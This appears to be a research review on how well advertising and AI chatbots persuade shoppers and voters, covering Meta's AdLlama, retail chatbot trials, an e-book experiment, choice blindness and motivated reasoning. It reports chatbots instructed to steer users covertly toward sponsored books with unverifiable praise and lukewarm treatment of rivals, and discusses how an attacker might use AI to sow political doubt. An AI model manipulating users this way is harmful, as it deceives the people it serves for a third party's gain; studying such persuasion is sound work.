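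Gordon and colleagues then checked what they would have concluded without control groups. They used machine learning and more than 5,000 facts about each user to compare people who saw an advertisement with similar people who did not. For final steps, their better method gave a median lift of 24%, nearly five times the true figure. Facebook shows advertisements to people it predicts will respond, and even this much data could not fully correct for that. Some of advertising's reputation for persuasion may therefore come from reaching people who were about to buy anyway.

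### AI-written advertisements and shop assistants

An AI system could improve on these results by learning from far more feedback than any copywriter receives. *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues, 2025) describes Meta's attempt to do this. Many Facebook advertisers had already tried several texts with the same picture and audience. Meta used the results to train a model that predicts which of two texts will attract more clicks, then trained a language model, AdLlama, to write texts that the first model would score highly.

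In a ten-week test in early 2024, about half of 34,849 American advertisers received AdLlama, and the rest received another model that had only learned to imitate examples of good advertisements. Advertisers with AdLlama got clicks on about 3.3% of their advertisement views, compared with 3.1% for the others, a relative increase of 6.7%. They also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements. Facebook favours the versions that perform best, so some of the increase in clicks may have come from having more versions to choose from.

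Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they used clicks as a stand-in for purchases, which were too rare to train on. Clicks probably overstate the model's effect on sales. *The Online Display Ad Effectiveness Funnel & Carryover* (Johnson, Lewis and Nubbemeyer, 2017) studied 432 experiments with Google's display ads and found that the extra visitors the ads brought to a website were less likely to buy than its usual visitors. A 10% increase in visits typically came with only about a 5% increase in conversions, the purchases or other actions that advertisers wanted. If the same ratio holds for clicks on Facebook, AdLlama's improvement would mean about 3% more purchases. AdLlama was a small model even for its time, and it learned from a single batch of old data. A current model that kept learning from its own results might do considerably better.

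Newer field experiments have measured sales directly. *Generative AI and Sales Productivity* (Fang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) reports seven experiments that a large cross-border online retailer ran between September 2023 and June 2024. One of the researchers worked for the retailer and two others were its consultants. A chatbot that answered questions before a purchase had the largest effect, raising sales by 16.3% among the people who contacted it. Only about 7% of them bought anything, so this amounts to roughly one extra buyer per hundred. Using AI to interpret search queries or to write product descriptions raised sales by 2–3%.

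Fang and colleagues found no detectable effect on sales when the retailer used AI for advertising. In one experiment, which included more than 13 million customers, the retailer sent personalised messages to people's phones. In the other, AI rewrote the titles of about half of 1.2 million products for Google advertisements. Neither was a strong test of AI persuasion, because only about 40% of the treatment group in the phone experiment received any AI-written messages, and the retailer had not trained the title-writing model for advertising.

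The comparison groups explain much of this pattern. Customers without the chatbot received an automatic notice that no one was available to help, and nearly half of the products that the retailer sold itself had little or no written description. In both cases, AI supplied something that had been missing, whereas in the advertising experiments it replaced text that people had already written. The added sales came from more people buying, not from buyers spending more. Product returns did not rise and ratings did not fall, which is some evidence that customers were not talked into things they regretted. Newer and less active customers responded most. Fang and colleagues think the chatbot may have both informed and persuaded people, but without transcripts they can't tell how much each contributed.

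### The e-book experiment

The strongest evidence that an AI can steer purchases comes from an experiment in which researchers told the AI to steer them. In January and February 2026, Salvi and colleagues recruited 2,012 Americans who regularly read e-books and asked each to choose one to receive as a gift. The catalogue held 5,495 popular titles at an average price of $7.40. The researchers randomly labelled a fifth of the books each person saw as sponsored, so sponsored books were on average no better or worse than the others.

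Some participants used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books at the top. The others talked to a chatbot running on one of five leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. There were four versions of the chatbot:

- **Placement.** It showed sponsored books first but described every book neutrally.
- **Persuasion.** It had instructions to steer people towards the sponsored books.
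- **Persuasion with labels.** It did the same, but participants read a warning beforehand and saw the word "Sponsored" beside the books.
- **Concealed persuasion.** It had instructions to persuade people without letting them notice.

The table shows how many participants chose a sponsored book and the persuasion rate, calculated with the search page as the control. Detection accuracy is the share of the books a participant named as promoted that were sponsored. Participants who noticed no bias scored zero.

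| | Chose a sponsored book | Persuasion rate | Detection accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search page | 22.4% | – | 2.9% |
| Chatbot, placement | 26.8% | 6% | 3.6% |
| Chatbot, persuasion | 61.2% | 50% | 17.9% |
| Chatbot, persuasion with labels | 55.5% | 43% | 35.1% |
| Chatbot, concealed persuasion | 40.7% | 24% | 9.5% |

Listing sponsored books first on the search page had little effect on what people chose. People choosing at random would have picked a sponsored book 20% of the time, and people using the search page did not clearly exceed that rate. Moving the same kind of placement into a chat made no significant difference either. Choices changed greatly only when the chatbot argued for particular books, and the change was similar for all five models.

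The difference between 61.2% and 55.5% was not statistically significant, so the labels may have given little protection or none. Concealment reduced the chatbot's influence by about 20 points but also made it much harder to notice. These two comparisons are less reliable than the others because Salvi and colleagues tested the labelled and concealed versions about two weeks after the rest, with new participants.

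Most people who missed the steering did so because they suspected nothing. Only 22% of those who talked to the openly persuasive chatbot reported any bias. When they did, about 80% of the books they named were sponsored.

In the transcripts, the chatbots praised sponsored books in glowing terms almost every time and often explained why a book would suit that particular reader. They also made claims about a book's reputation that no one could check from the catalogue, although outright falsehoods were rare. They attached warnings to the other books or described them briefly and flatly. Descriptions of sponsored books were 67 words longer on average.

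People were most likely to choose a sponsored book when the chatbot had been lukewarm about the alternatives. Praise for the sponsored book did not predict their choices, possibly because nearly every conversation contained a lot of it. These are correlations, since the chatbots chose their own tactics and may have adapted them to how receptive each person seemed. But the pattern makes sense when a reader might enjoy several books about equally, because a mild doubt about one is then enough reason to pick another.

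### What the readers had changed their minds about

The openly persuasive chatbot had a persuasion rate of 50%, about 2,500 times that of the median Facebook experiment. Much of that gap is due to the situation rather than the persuader's skill. Most people who see an advertisement on Facebook are not shopping, and the advertiser has to get them to spend money. Salvi and colleagues' participants had come to pick a book, had to choose one, and would pay nothing for it. They also had no prior commitment to a rival title. The researchers had asked them not to look the books up online, so nearly everything they learned about the alternatives came from the chatbot.

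Salvi and colleagues also tested how much people valued the book they had chosen by offering each participant a dollar in place of it. Between 30% and 39% of each group kept the book, and the differences between groups were not statistically significant, although the researchers had predicted that the chatbots would raise this share. Chatbot users were more satisfied with the experience, but no more confident that the book would suit them and no more likely to expect to read it within a month.

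Salvi and colleagues interpret the result as a sign that the chatbots produced "genuine conviction", because people who had merely gone along with a recommendation should have been quicker to give up the book for cash. The inference is reasonable, and it counts against the idea that the chatbots pushed people into books they disliked.

However, this is weak evidence of conviction. About two thirds of participants gave up their book for a dollar, whether or not anyone had tried to persuade them, and in a pilot almost everyone gave it up for two dollars. Equal shares could have kept the book because the persuaded readers were as convinced as the others, or because hardly anyone was attached to a particular title. Someone who liked two novels equally would value the chosen one just as much if the chatbot had tipped the choice.

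The test could also have missed a real difference. Persuasion changed the choice of about 39% of people. If those people had been ten percentage points less likely than the rest to keep their book, the share of the whole group who kept theirs would have fallen by only about four points, which is too little to detect reliably with 400 people in each group.

After the cash offer, the researchers revealed which books were sponsored and let everyone decide again. The share keeping their book fell by about 5 percentage points in all three persuasion groups and by 3.2 points in the chatbot placement group. In the search group it fell by 1.2 points, which was not significant. Most people who had kept their book still kept it, as Salvi and colleagues emphasise, but only about a third had kept it to begin with, so a net loss of 5 points is about one in seven of them. Some may have thought less of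 the book, while others may have just resented the deception. The drop was just as large among people who had seen the labels all along, which suggests they had not taken in what "Sponsored" meant for the advice they were getting.

A better test of conviction would let participants swap the sponsored book for the one they had nearly chosen, with a neutral description of both. A month later, they would be asked whether they had read the book they chose. People who really prefer the sponsored book should refuse the swap, while those whom the chatbot only nudged in a close decision should often accept.

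It is at least possible to redirect a choice without changing the preferences behind it. *Selective Elicitation as a Commercial Influence Channel* (Li, 2026) demonstrated this with simulated shoppers whose preferences were fixed in the program. One AI asked the shopper a question about two products, and a second AI, which was not told who the sponsor was, recommended one based on the answer. When the first AI was told to ask about the sponsored product's main strength and leave out its rival's, the second recommended the sponsored product in 70% of cases, up from 40%. A milder instruction, which only mentioned that the platform would profit from the sale, had no effect. No humans took part, so the size of the effect is weak evidence of how real shoppers would respond.

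Records of ordinary conversations don't yet show whether AI advice changes what people buy. Tannenbaum (2026), in *Purchase Advice and Observable Buyer Responses in Real AI Conversations*, examined 67 exchanges from 2023 to 2025 in which people asked an AI for help with a purchase, mostly of hotel rooms and travel. The AI suggested options in 52 of them, but none of the users in those exchanges then reported buying anything or deciding against it. Tannenbaum, who works for a company that helps brands appear in AI answers, also cites a July 2026 survey of American adults. Among those who used AI at least occasionally, 57.5% said they had bought something on a chatbot's recommendation, and the same share said information from a chatbot had led them to decide against a purchase.

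## Attitude strength in shoppers and in voters

Most of the e-book readers gave up their chosen book for a dollar, so any liking they had for it had little effect on what they did. Psychologists would call that a weak attitude. Applying lessons from selling to political persuasion assumes that what works on weak attitudes also works on strong ones. People have plenty of weak attitudes about politics and some strong ones about products, so the difference between weak and strong attitudes is not simply the difference between voters and shoppers.

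### What makes an attitude strong

Researchers define the strength of an attitude by its effects. *Theoretical and Empirical Implications of Attitude Strength* (Miller and Peterson, 2004) lists four, following the psychologists Jon Krosnick and Richard Petty. A strong attitude lasts, resists attack, affects how a person takes in information, and guides behaviour. Someone who strongly likes a candidate will probably still like the candidate next year, be unmoved by a hostile advertisement, interpret news of a scandal charitably, and vote.

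An extreme attitude can be weak. In the 1960s, the psychologist William McGuire studied beliefs that almost nobody questions, such as the belief that people should brush their teeth every day. People often agreed with these beliefs completely but were easy to argue out of them because they had no practice defending them, according to Tormala and Rucker's (2025) chapter in *The Handbook of Social Psychology*.

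An engineer who has followed the debate about nuclear power for twenty years might rate her support for it at 55 out of 100, because she wants to keep the existing plants but thinks new ones cost too much. She has heard the main arguments on both sides and will probably say 55 again next year. Her moderate answer would be harder to change than the toothbrusher's extreme one. Someone who has never thought about nuclear power might also say 55, so a persuader can't tell from the number alone how hard an answer will be to change.

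Several things tend to make an attitude stronger or weaker:

- Importance is how much a person cares about the attitude. In one experiment that Tormala and Rucker review, people imagined either a car accident or a disappointing holiday and drew a picture of it. Those who had imagined the accident then rated traffic safety as more important.
- Certainty is how sure a person is of the attitude. People can be certain of opinions that they consider trivial.
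- Accessibility is how quickly the attitude comes to mind. People who had written down their opinions of some puzzles three times later gave them faster than people who had done so once.
- Knowledge helps people to answer objections. Feeling knowledgeable also predicts strength, even though it has little to do with how much a person really knows.
- Ambivalence means having both positive and negative reactions to the same thing. Ambivalent people are easier to persuade and more likely to put off a decision.
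- Moral conviction is the sense that an attitude is a matter of right and wrong. In one study, researchers gave people false feedback that their attitudes rested on either morality or tradition. The attitudes predicted people's intentions better when they believed the basis was moral.

The importance and certainty of an attitude don't always rise and fall together. Miller and Peterson describe studies in which heavy news coverage of global warming made people's attitudes to it more important to them but no more certain. Of the two, only importance predicted whether people voted, and only certainty predicted whether they found more than one presidential candidate acceptable. Eaton, Majka and Visser (2008) therefore argue that "attitude strength" is an umbrella term for several separate things. So a persuader may make someone less sure of an opinion without making them care less about it.

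### Why many political opinions are weak

In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse reported that many Americans did not hold stable opinions on policy. Interviewers had asked the same people the same questions in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical issue, only about 13 in 20 people took the same side two years later, compared with the 10 in 20 expected by chance. Converse concluded that a minority had real opinions on a given issue and that many of the others answered more or less at random.

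Party loyalty is much steadier. A study cited in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) found party affiliation to be stable over almost four decades. A committed partisan can therefore have only weak opinions about much of what the party proposes.

In the 1990s, John Zaller, another political scientist, offered the receive-accept-sample model as an explanation. In this model, people pick up arguments from the news and conversation, accept some of them, and answer a survey question using whichever ones come to mind, so their answers need not be random.

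Zaller assumed that people reject an argument only if it conflicts with their leanings and they know enough about politics to notice the conflict. Suppose a city is considering allowing apartment blocks on streets of single-family houses. In March, a voter hears on the radio that high rents are driving nurses out of the city. In May, a neighbour tells her that new apartments would overcrowd the local school. Nobody has told her which party favours the apartments, so she accepts both arguments.

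A voter told a pollster in June that she opposed some proposed apartments, just after walking past the school at closing time. In September, just after a friend had complained about a rent increase, she told another pollster that she supported the apartments. Both answers were sincere, and she heard no new argument about the apartments in between. If she had first heard the argument about rents from a politician she distrusts, she might have rejected it, and would then have opposed the apartments both times.

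In Zaller's model, people who follow politics closely hear more arguments but are better at rejecting those that don't suit them, while people who ignore politics would accept almost any argument but hear very few. The easiest people to persuade may therefore be those in between. Miller and Peterson add that a person's answer to a political question depends on what comes to mind only if the person is ambivalent. Someone who dislikes everything a president has done will give the same answer regardless.

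In 1975, Christopher Achen challenged this picture, arguing that much of the instability came from the survey questions. People with settled opinions may still give different answers to a vague question, or hesitate between two points on a scale. Once he corrected for this kind of error, opinions looked far more stable.

Converse's figure of 13 in 20 is consistent with both views. It would arise if 30% of people had fixed opinions and the other 70% picked a side at random, or if everyone had an opinion and gave their usual answer 77% of the time.

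Stephen Ansolabehere, Jonathan Rodden and James Snyder supported Achen's view in 2008 by averaging people's answers to many questions on the same broad topic, so that random errors would partly cancel out. For example, if people's opinions never changed but their answers to any one question were so noisy that they correlated at only 0.4 between two interviews, averaging ten equally noisy questions would raise the correlation to 0.87.

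This is a good reason to think that most voters have fairly stable general leanings, such as on how much the government should spend. It is a less convincing reason to think they have stable opinions on particular proposals. A voter may always lean towards public spending and still have no opinion about bonds for the local water district, and a persuader who wants the bonds to pass only needs to win the voter's support for the bonds.

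### Defending answers they had not given

Researchers in Sweden secretly reversed people's answers to questions, then asked them to explain those answers. People often failed to notice the change and gave reasons for answers they had not chosen, a result that is harder to blame on vague questions. The researchers call this choice blindness. They had already found it with photographs of faces and, as they explain in Scientific American, with jam.

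Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, approached 160 people in a park with a survey on a clipboard. Half rated their agreement with general moral principles, and the rest with statements about current issues, such as whether the government should be allowed to monitor email to fight crime. Some statements on the first page were on a slip of paper stuck lightly over statements with the opposite meaning. When people folded the page back, the slip stuck to glue on the back of the clipboard and exposed the reversed statements. A person who had strongly agreed with banning surveillance now appeared to have strongly agreed with allowing it.

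Each participant read out and explained three of their answers, two of which the researchers had reversed. Participants missed about half of the reversals, and 69% missed at least one. Many gave coherent arguments for the opposite of what they had said a few minutes earlier. They noticed more often when their original answers were extreme, but still missed 31% of the reversals of answers at the very end of the scale. Those who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing.

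In *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong* (Hall, Strandberg et al., 2013), the team then tried the method during the 2010 Swedish election campaign, a close race between a left-wing and a right-wing coalition. They asked people how they intended to vote and what they thought about twelve issues that divided the coalitions. For 113 of them, an experimenter covertly pasted false answers over the real ones so that their total score favoured the other coalition. These participants corrected only 22% of the altered answers they discussed, and 92% accepted the altered total score.

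Their voting intentions then moved by an average of 16 points towards the false score on a 100-point scale, compared with 2 points in a control group whose answers were unaltered. Hall and colleagues conclude that 48% were willing to consider changing coalition. That is a generous count, because it includes 12% who were undecided both before and after and 6% who began undecided and then picked a side. Only 29% gave up the side they had started on. Of these, about a third (10% of the whole sample) switched to the other coalition, and the rest became undecided. About half of the people who were not influenced mentioned their ideological identity or how they had voted before.

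*A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions* (Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues, 2017) repeated the experiment before Argentina's 2015 presidential run-off and did not find the effect on voting intentions. The 56 people tested in the street missed 60% of the alterations, but none of those who favoured a candidate switched to the other one. In an online version that 3,106 people completed, 5% of those with altered answers changed their voting intention, compared with 3.9% of the control group, a difference that was not statistically significant. People also reported less confidence in the altered answers than in their real ones, even when they accepted the altered ones, so they may have partly registered that something was wrong.

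Strandberg, Olson and colleagues (2020), in *Depolarizing American voters*, found something similar in New York shortly before the 2016 election. They made people's ratings of Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump look more moderate than they were. Participants corrected only 12% of the altered ratings they discussed, and 94% of participants gave reasons for being so open-minded. But when asked how competent each candidate was, they gave answers no more moderate than the control group's.

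Some of the Swedes' changes in policy opinion lasted. In the 2018 study, Strandberg and colleagues altered two answers for each of 140 people and did not tell them about the changes until a week later. People accepted about half of the alterations. When they answered the same questions again soon afterwards, 73% of their answers on those issues had moved to the opposite side. A week later, 41% were still on the opposite side, compared with 12% of unaltered answers.

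People may have accepted the alterations mainly where their opinions were already weak, so these percentages may overstate the effect on a typical opinion. A fairer measure counts every altered answer, whether or not people corrected it. By that measure, opinions initially moved about 13 points on a 100-point scale, and a week later they were still about 5 points from where they would otherwise have been. Among people who accepted an alteration, those who had to give reasons for the false answer initially moved about 10 points further than those who only confirmed it. This fits the idea that people are persuaded by their own thoughts about a message.

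It is unclear how to predict whose opinions will change. In the 2018 study, people were most likely to correct manipulated responses when their original opinions were both extreme and confident. *Correction of Manipulated Responses in the Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Strandberg, Hall and colleagues, 2019) reports a later experiment with 118 people, mostly students, in which only extremity clearly predicted corrections. The importance people gave an issue and their confidence in their opinion did not, although the sample was too small to rule out a modest effect.

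These experiments show that many people don't remember their policy opinions well enough to notice when a different answer is substituted. They are weaker evidence about persuasion, because nobody offered an argument and people had good reason to trust a record of their own answers. A campaign can't normally change what voters remember saying. An AI assistant that keeps notes on its users' opinions might be able to, but none of these studies tested that.

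### Four kinds of attitude

If both shoppers and voters have weak and strong attitudes, there are four cases to compare.

| | Weak attitude | Strong attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Product | A razor bought out of habit. An empty shelf or a friend's recommendation may be enough to change it. | A make of motorcycle ridden for thirty years. The rider has an answer to every rival brochure. |
| Politics | A view on who should run elementary schools, formed while filling in a survey. The next argument may reverse it. | Moral opposition to capital punishment. A good argument about deterrence does little. |

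An attitude's strength is probably a better guide to a persuader's chances of success than whether it concerns a product or politics. The Argentine voters who defended policies they had earlier rejected would not change their vote a few minutes later. Both attitudes were political and belonged to the same people, so the subject can't explain the difference. Similarly, among shoppers, the yogurt advertisements worked mainly on households that had never bought the product.

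Researchers define strong attitudes partly by their resistance to change, so it would be circular to call an attitude strong because it survived an attack and then explain its survival by its strength. To test this claim, they would need to measure features such as importance, knowledge and ambivalence before the attack, and the choice-blindness results suggest that asking people to rate their own attitudes is not always enough. The evidence also doesn't compare the motorcyclist directly with the opponent of capital punishment. Politics might still add some resistance of its own, for example because fellow partisans keep supplying counterarguments.

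Strong attitudes aren't resistant to every kind of message. Tormala and Rucker describe an experiment in which people read arguments against recycling. Those who saw recycling as a moral matter were more persuaded by moral objections than by practical ones. *Attitude Strength* (2023), a review of the field, reports that some persuasion techniques may even work better on strong attitudes than on weak ones.

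A consumer boycott can test whether product type or attitude strength makes a choice hard to change, because it can involve a cheap product and, for some people, a strong attitude. In April 2023, many American conservatives stopped buying Bud Light after the brewer sent a personalised can to a transgender influencer. Bud Light lost its position as the country's best-selling beer within months and did not regain it the following year. Judging by product type, drinkers should have been easy to win back, since beer is cheap and has many substitutes, but for some of them the beer had become a sign of which side they were on (*Identity, motivated reasoning and the response to evidence*).

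But sales figures don't show how many drinkers felt that way. Others may have switched because their friends did, found that another light beer tasted much the same, and kept buying it out of habit. To separate the two groups, researchers would need to have asked drinkers at the start of the boycott how strongly they felt, then tracked what they bought.

Most people have no firm opinion on an unfamiliar ballot measure, even though it is a political decision. If attitude strength is what matters, the first good argument should move many voters, and a good reply should move many of them back. *Durable attitude change using active processing* (2025), a University of Waterloo thesis, offers a rough comparison. People talked to a chatbot running on GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, about free trade or about legalising the sale of kidneys, which few people have had reason to consider in detail. Arguments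 from consequences, moral duty, emotion and personal stories all shifted attitudes, and most of the changes lasted at least a week.

We would expect the initial shifts if people's attitudes were weak. Their persistence is more surprising, but thinking about the chatbot's arguments may have left people with stronger attitudes than they started with. They also heard no organised reply, whereas voters on a real measure often would. If a party those voters support then took a side, their attitudes toward the measure could soon stop being weak.

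### Lowering confidence and raising it

Persuaders can also try to change how strongly people hold an opinion without changing which side they are on. *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes* describes an experiment in which 1,968 people talked to GPT-4 about issues such as housing, immigration and economic policy. The researchers told the AI to strengthen the person's view, weaken it, or discuss something nonpolitical. Its attempts to weaken views reduced people's confidence for up to 21 days, but the researchers found no evidence that it could make people more confident.

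Sevi and Mekik, in *AI Undermines Political Conviction More than It Reinforces It*, appear to describe the same project and report an average fall in confidence of about 4 percentage points. They analyzed 1,293 people who took part both times, with the second survey 10 to 21 days after the conversation. They are slightly more cautious about the asymmetry, concluding that GPT-4 lowered confidence more reliably than it raised it.

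Lowering confidence might be easier than raising it because people who are already sure of a view have little room to become surer on a questionnaire. They have also probably heard most of the arguments for their own side, so an opposing argument is more likely to be new to them. Confidence is only one part of attitude strength, so the results don't show whether people cared less about the issues or became less likely to act on them.

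A small loss of confidence could still be enough for an attacker who only needs to create doubt. For example, if the conversations leave supporters of a new regulation with mixed feelings, some may decide to wait for more evidence, which could delay the regulation even if they never come to oppose it. Four points is a small change in one person, but it could matter on a closely divided question if the same AI talked to millions of people.

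Doubt might make a rival candidate more acceptable to voters without reducing turnout. In the studies that Miller and Peterson describe, certainty was related to which candidates people would accept but not to whether they voted. Doubt can also backfire because, according to the 2023 review, people whose certainty is threatened sometimes act to restore it and can end up behaving more extremely than people who were sure all along.

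These results are much less useful to an attacker who needs commitment, such as followers who will donate for years or keep a secret under pressure. Those followers must hold a belief strongly, and making them doubt their old beliefs doesn't give them a new one. The attacker might do better by having people practise defending the new belief, since McGuire's participants gave way on toothbrushing for lack of practice in defending it, and the Swedish participants moved further when they had to supply the reasons themselves. Three rounds of conversation with GPT-4 are a weak test of that approach, because people usually build commitment over months or years, by acting on a belief alongside others who share it.

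## Identity, motivated reasoning and the response to evidence

People who share a belief with their friends have a reason to keep it whether or not it is true. If that reason is strong enough, excellent evidence could fail to persuade a partisan but easily persuade someone choosing a razor. Many psychologists and political scientists have thought this usually happens. Experiments from the past decade suggest that partisans respond to evidence more than those researchers expected, though often without becoming less partisan.

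### Accuracy goals and directional goals

Motivated reasoning is weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one wants rather than an accurate one. Most research on it starts from the distinction Kunda (1990) drew in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning* between accuracy goals, where a person wants the right answer, whatever it is, and directional goals, where a person wants a particular answer.

Accuracy goals tend to make people think harder. In studies that Kunda reviews, people who expected to justify their judgements relied less on first impressions. This happened only if they had this expectation before they saw the information, which suggests that they read more carefully rather than just trying to look good afterwards. Thinking harder doesn't always help. In another study, people who expected to justify their predictions gave more weight to irrelevant details.

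Kunda argues that people with a directional goal, meaning a wish to reach a particular conclusion, can't simply believe what they like. They look for a justification that would persuade a neutral observer, and accept the conclusion they want only if they find one. The bias comes from how they search. A student who wants to believe that she will do well at university may remember her past successes more readily than her failures, without noticing that a different wish would have brought different memories to mind. If she can't remember enough successes, she has to accept the unwelcome conclusion. On this account, strong enough evidence should persuade even a committed partisan.

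In 2006, the political scientists Charles Taber and Milton Lodge looked for this kind of biased search in politics. They gave students arguments for and against gun control and affirmative action, and asked them to set their opinions aside when rating the arguments. The students still rated arguments for their own side as stronger. They also spent longer on opposing arguments, thinking of objections, which Taber and Lodge called disconfirmation bias. The views of students who had strong opinions or knew the most about politics tended to become more extreme. Careful reading makes a good argument for a razor more persuasive, but here it seemed to help students keep the opinions they already had.

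### What a wrong belief costs the believer

Why would anyone want a particular answer about gun control? Dan Kahan, a law professor at Yale, proposed that people are protecting their place in a group. Kahan, Peters and colleagues (2017), in *Motivated numeracy and enlightened self-government*, call this identity-protective cognition. It is motivated reasoning whose aim is to keep one's standing in a group that holds a given belief. Their argument has four steps:

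1. One person's opinion about a public question, such as climate change, has almost no effect on policy or on the climate. Being wrong about it therefore costs that person nothing.
2. Some beliefs about public questions have become signs of membership in a group and loyalty to it.
3. Someone who rejects such a belief can lose the trust of friends and neighbours, and sometimes work or customers.
4. It therefore makes sense for each individual to treat evidence in whatever way protects the group's belief, even if the belief is false.

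A country full of people reasoning this way will be slow to agree on the facts it needs for good policy, which can badly harm everyone. But even a person who understood this would have no incentive to be the first to change.

Shoppers have a stronger personal incentive than partisans to respond to evidence. Someone who ignores good evidence that a razor is bad gets cut, probably within the week, whereas a mistaken vote does the voter almost no harm. A better razor also gives the buyer a better shave, but a political persuader with better evidence can offer a partisan little to make up for a friendship strained by changing their mind.

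These incentives apply to only some political questions, and to some non-political ones. Kahan and colleagues stress that very few facts become signs of group membership. Americans don't divide by party over whether antibiotics work, for example. Beer can become such a sign, as it did for some drinkers during the Bud Light boycott. A man who orders a Bud Light in front of friends who have given it up risks the same kind of disapproval as a partisan who disagrees with his party on climate change.

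The fourth step is the most doubtful. Friends can punish only what they see and hear, so a partisan could keep their approval by repeating the group's view in public while privately believing something else. The incentive therefore explains what people say better than what they think. Kahan could reply that pretending for years is harder than believing. Researchers can test whether partisans believe what they say, and several have done so by paying people for correct answers.

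### The gun-control experiment

Kahan and colleagues tested their theory in 2013 on 1,111 American adults. Each person saw a table of invented results and had to say what it showed. For some people, the table described a trial of a skin cream:

| | Rash got better | Rash got worse |
|---|---|---|
| Used the cream | 223 | 75 |
| Did not use the cream | 107 | 21 |

About 75% of the people who used the cream got better, compared with 84% of those who didn't, so the users did worse. The cream seems to work at first glance because 223 is the largest number in the table, but many more people used the cream than went without it. A second version swapped the column headings, so that the cream had helped but looked harmful at first glance. Two further versions used the same numbers to show whether crime fell or rose in cities that had or had not banned people from carrying concealed handguns.

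The problem was hard, and 59% of people got it wrong. The researchers had also used nine questions to measure everyone's numeracy, the ability and inclination to reason with numbers. If people disagree about gun control because they misunderstand the evidence, liberals and conservatives with high numeracy should agree more about what the table shows.

Instead they agreed less. Politics made no meaningful difference to answers about the skin cream. On the gun ban, people were more likely to answer correctly when the correct answer fitted their politics than when it contradicted them. The gap was 45 percentage points among those with high numeracy (seven questions right) and 25 points among those with low numeracy (three right). Kahan and colleagues concluded that numerate people did the arithmetic only when they disliked the tempting wrong answer. They called this effect motivated numeracy.

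If this is right, the partisans best able to understand evidence are the hardest to persuade with it. But the difference between the two gaps was 20 points, with a margin of error of 16 points, which is limited evidence for such a strong conclusion.

Other researchers have mostly failed to find the effect. Persson, Andersson and colleagues repeated the study with 3,000 people in *A preregistered replication of motivated numeracy* (2021). Their results showed no general tendency for numeracy to increase political bias, according to Yu and Opfer in *Cognitive support for political partisans' understanding of policy data* (2024). Ballarini and Sloman had reported an earlier failure in *Reasons and the "Motivated Numeracy Effect"* (2017). Kahan objected in an email that their sample differed from the original in its size and in its spread of numeracy and ideology. Andrew Gelman's blog reproduced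 the email in *Dan Kahan tells this story* (2018).

Stagnaro, Tappin and Rand (2023) designed *No association between numerical ability and politically motivated reasoning* to meet that objection. They asked a nationally representative sample of 2,355 Americans about five divisive issues, using a panel that one of the original researchers had agreed was suitable. More numerate people did better whether or not they liked the correct answer. On gun control, the bias was larger among the less numerate (19 points) than among the more numerate (2 points), the reverse of the original finding, although the difference was not statistically significant.

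But Stagnaro and colleagues also found that, across all five issues, people were 9.3 percentage points more likely to read the table correctly when the answer suited their politics. Partisans therefore seem to treat evidence unevenly, but intelligence doesn't reliably make this bias worse. The bias doesn't appear on every topic. *COVID-19 and Politically Motivated Reasoning* (2022) reports a similar experiment about masks, vaccines and lockdowns, in which 1,114 Democrats and Republicans gave correct answers at about the same rate.

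Some of the bias may come from the difficulty of the arithmetic. In *Overcoming ideology-consistent biases*, Gustafsson, Lindholm and colleagues (2025) asked Europeans to judge from a table whether allowing Muslim prayer rooms increased support for extremism. The answers were biased when the table showed only raw numbers, but much less so when people saw it again with percentages added. Explaining how to work out the percentages helped only slightly. People may rely on their existing beliefs when checking the numbers takes too much effort. If so, an AI that does the arithmetic could make partisans more responsive to evidence.

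### Motives or prior beliefs

Even a consistent bias doesn't prove that people are reasoning toward the conclusion they want. Kunda described critics in the 1970s who argued that every apparent case of motivated reasoning could be explained by what people already believed. Ben Tappin, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand revived this objection in 2020 and 2021. Democrats and Republicans differ in what they think is true as well as in what they want to be true. Even a person with no stake in a question would judge new evidence partly by what they already knew, just as someone in a snowstorm would doubt a thermometer that read 40°C.

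Suppose one reader thinks there is an 80% chance that gun bans reduce crime, another thinks there is a 20% chance, and neither cares what the answer is. A researcher they have never heard of reports that bans do reduce crime. Both readers think there is a 50% chance that the researcher is reliable and always right, and a 50% chance that the researcher is incompetent and equally likely to report either result. By the rules of probability, the first reader should now be 92% sure that bans reduce crime, and the second should be 43% sure. The first should also think there is a 62% chance that the researcher is reliable, and the second only a 29% chance. To an observer, they would look like two partisans who judge studies by whether they agree with the results.

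The difference matters to a persuader because evidence can gradually change a prior belief, while a motive to protect the group would remain. But experiments that try to separate the two have given mixed results. When Stagnaro and colleagues took account of people's earlier beliefs about each policy, the effect of political identity fell only slightly, from 9.3 points to 8.1. By contrast, in a less representative sample of 1,000 Americans, Yu and Opfer found that numerate people read the table selectively in line with their earlier opinion on the question, not their politics. They did this even for the skin cream, which has nothing to do with any party.

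Bago, Rand and Pennycook (2023), in *Reasoning about climate change*, limited how much some people could think by giving them a memory task and little time. Those who could think more gave answers that were more consistent with their earlier beliefs about the climate, but they were no more partisan once the researchers accounted for those beliefs. Identity probably has some effect of its own, but it looks modest, and part of it could come from beliefs that a short survey question doesn't capture.

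### Moving in the same direction

The most worrying claim about motivated reasoning is that evidence drives opponents further apart. In a famous 1979 study, Stanford students who supported or opposed capital punishment read about two studies, one suggesting it deterred murder and one suggesting it didn't. Students on both sides said they had become more convinced of their original views. But the researchers asked the students how they thought their opinions had changed, instead of comparing their opinions before and after.

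Andrew Guess and Alexander Coppock later ran experiments that randomly varied which evidence people read and measured their opinions directly. Supporters and opponents both moved in the direction the evidence supported. Coppock's *Persuasion in Parallel* (2022) reports the same pattern across many experiments on policy issues. Opposed groups usually moved by small and similar amounts, so they stayed about as far apart as before. For example, two people who start at 30 and 70 on a 100-point scale are still 40 points apart after both move up four points.

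Coppock's results fit with Taber and Lodge's findings better than they first appear to, because people often dislike an opposing argument and rate it as weak, yet still move slightly towards it. The results also don't rule out motivated reasoning. In the example about gun bans, the second reader should have moved 23 points and the first only 12, so if two real partisans moved equally, one or both might have moved less than the evidence warranted. But the results count strongly against the idea that giving partisans evidence is useless.

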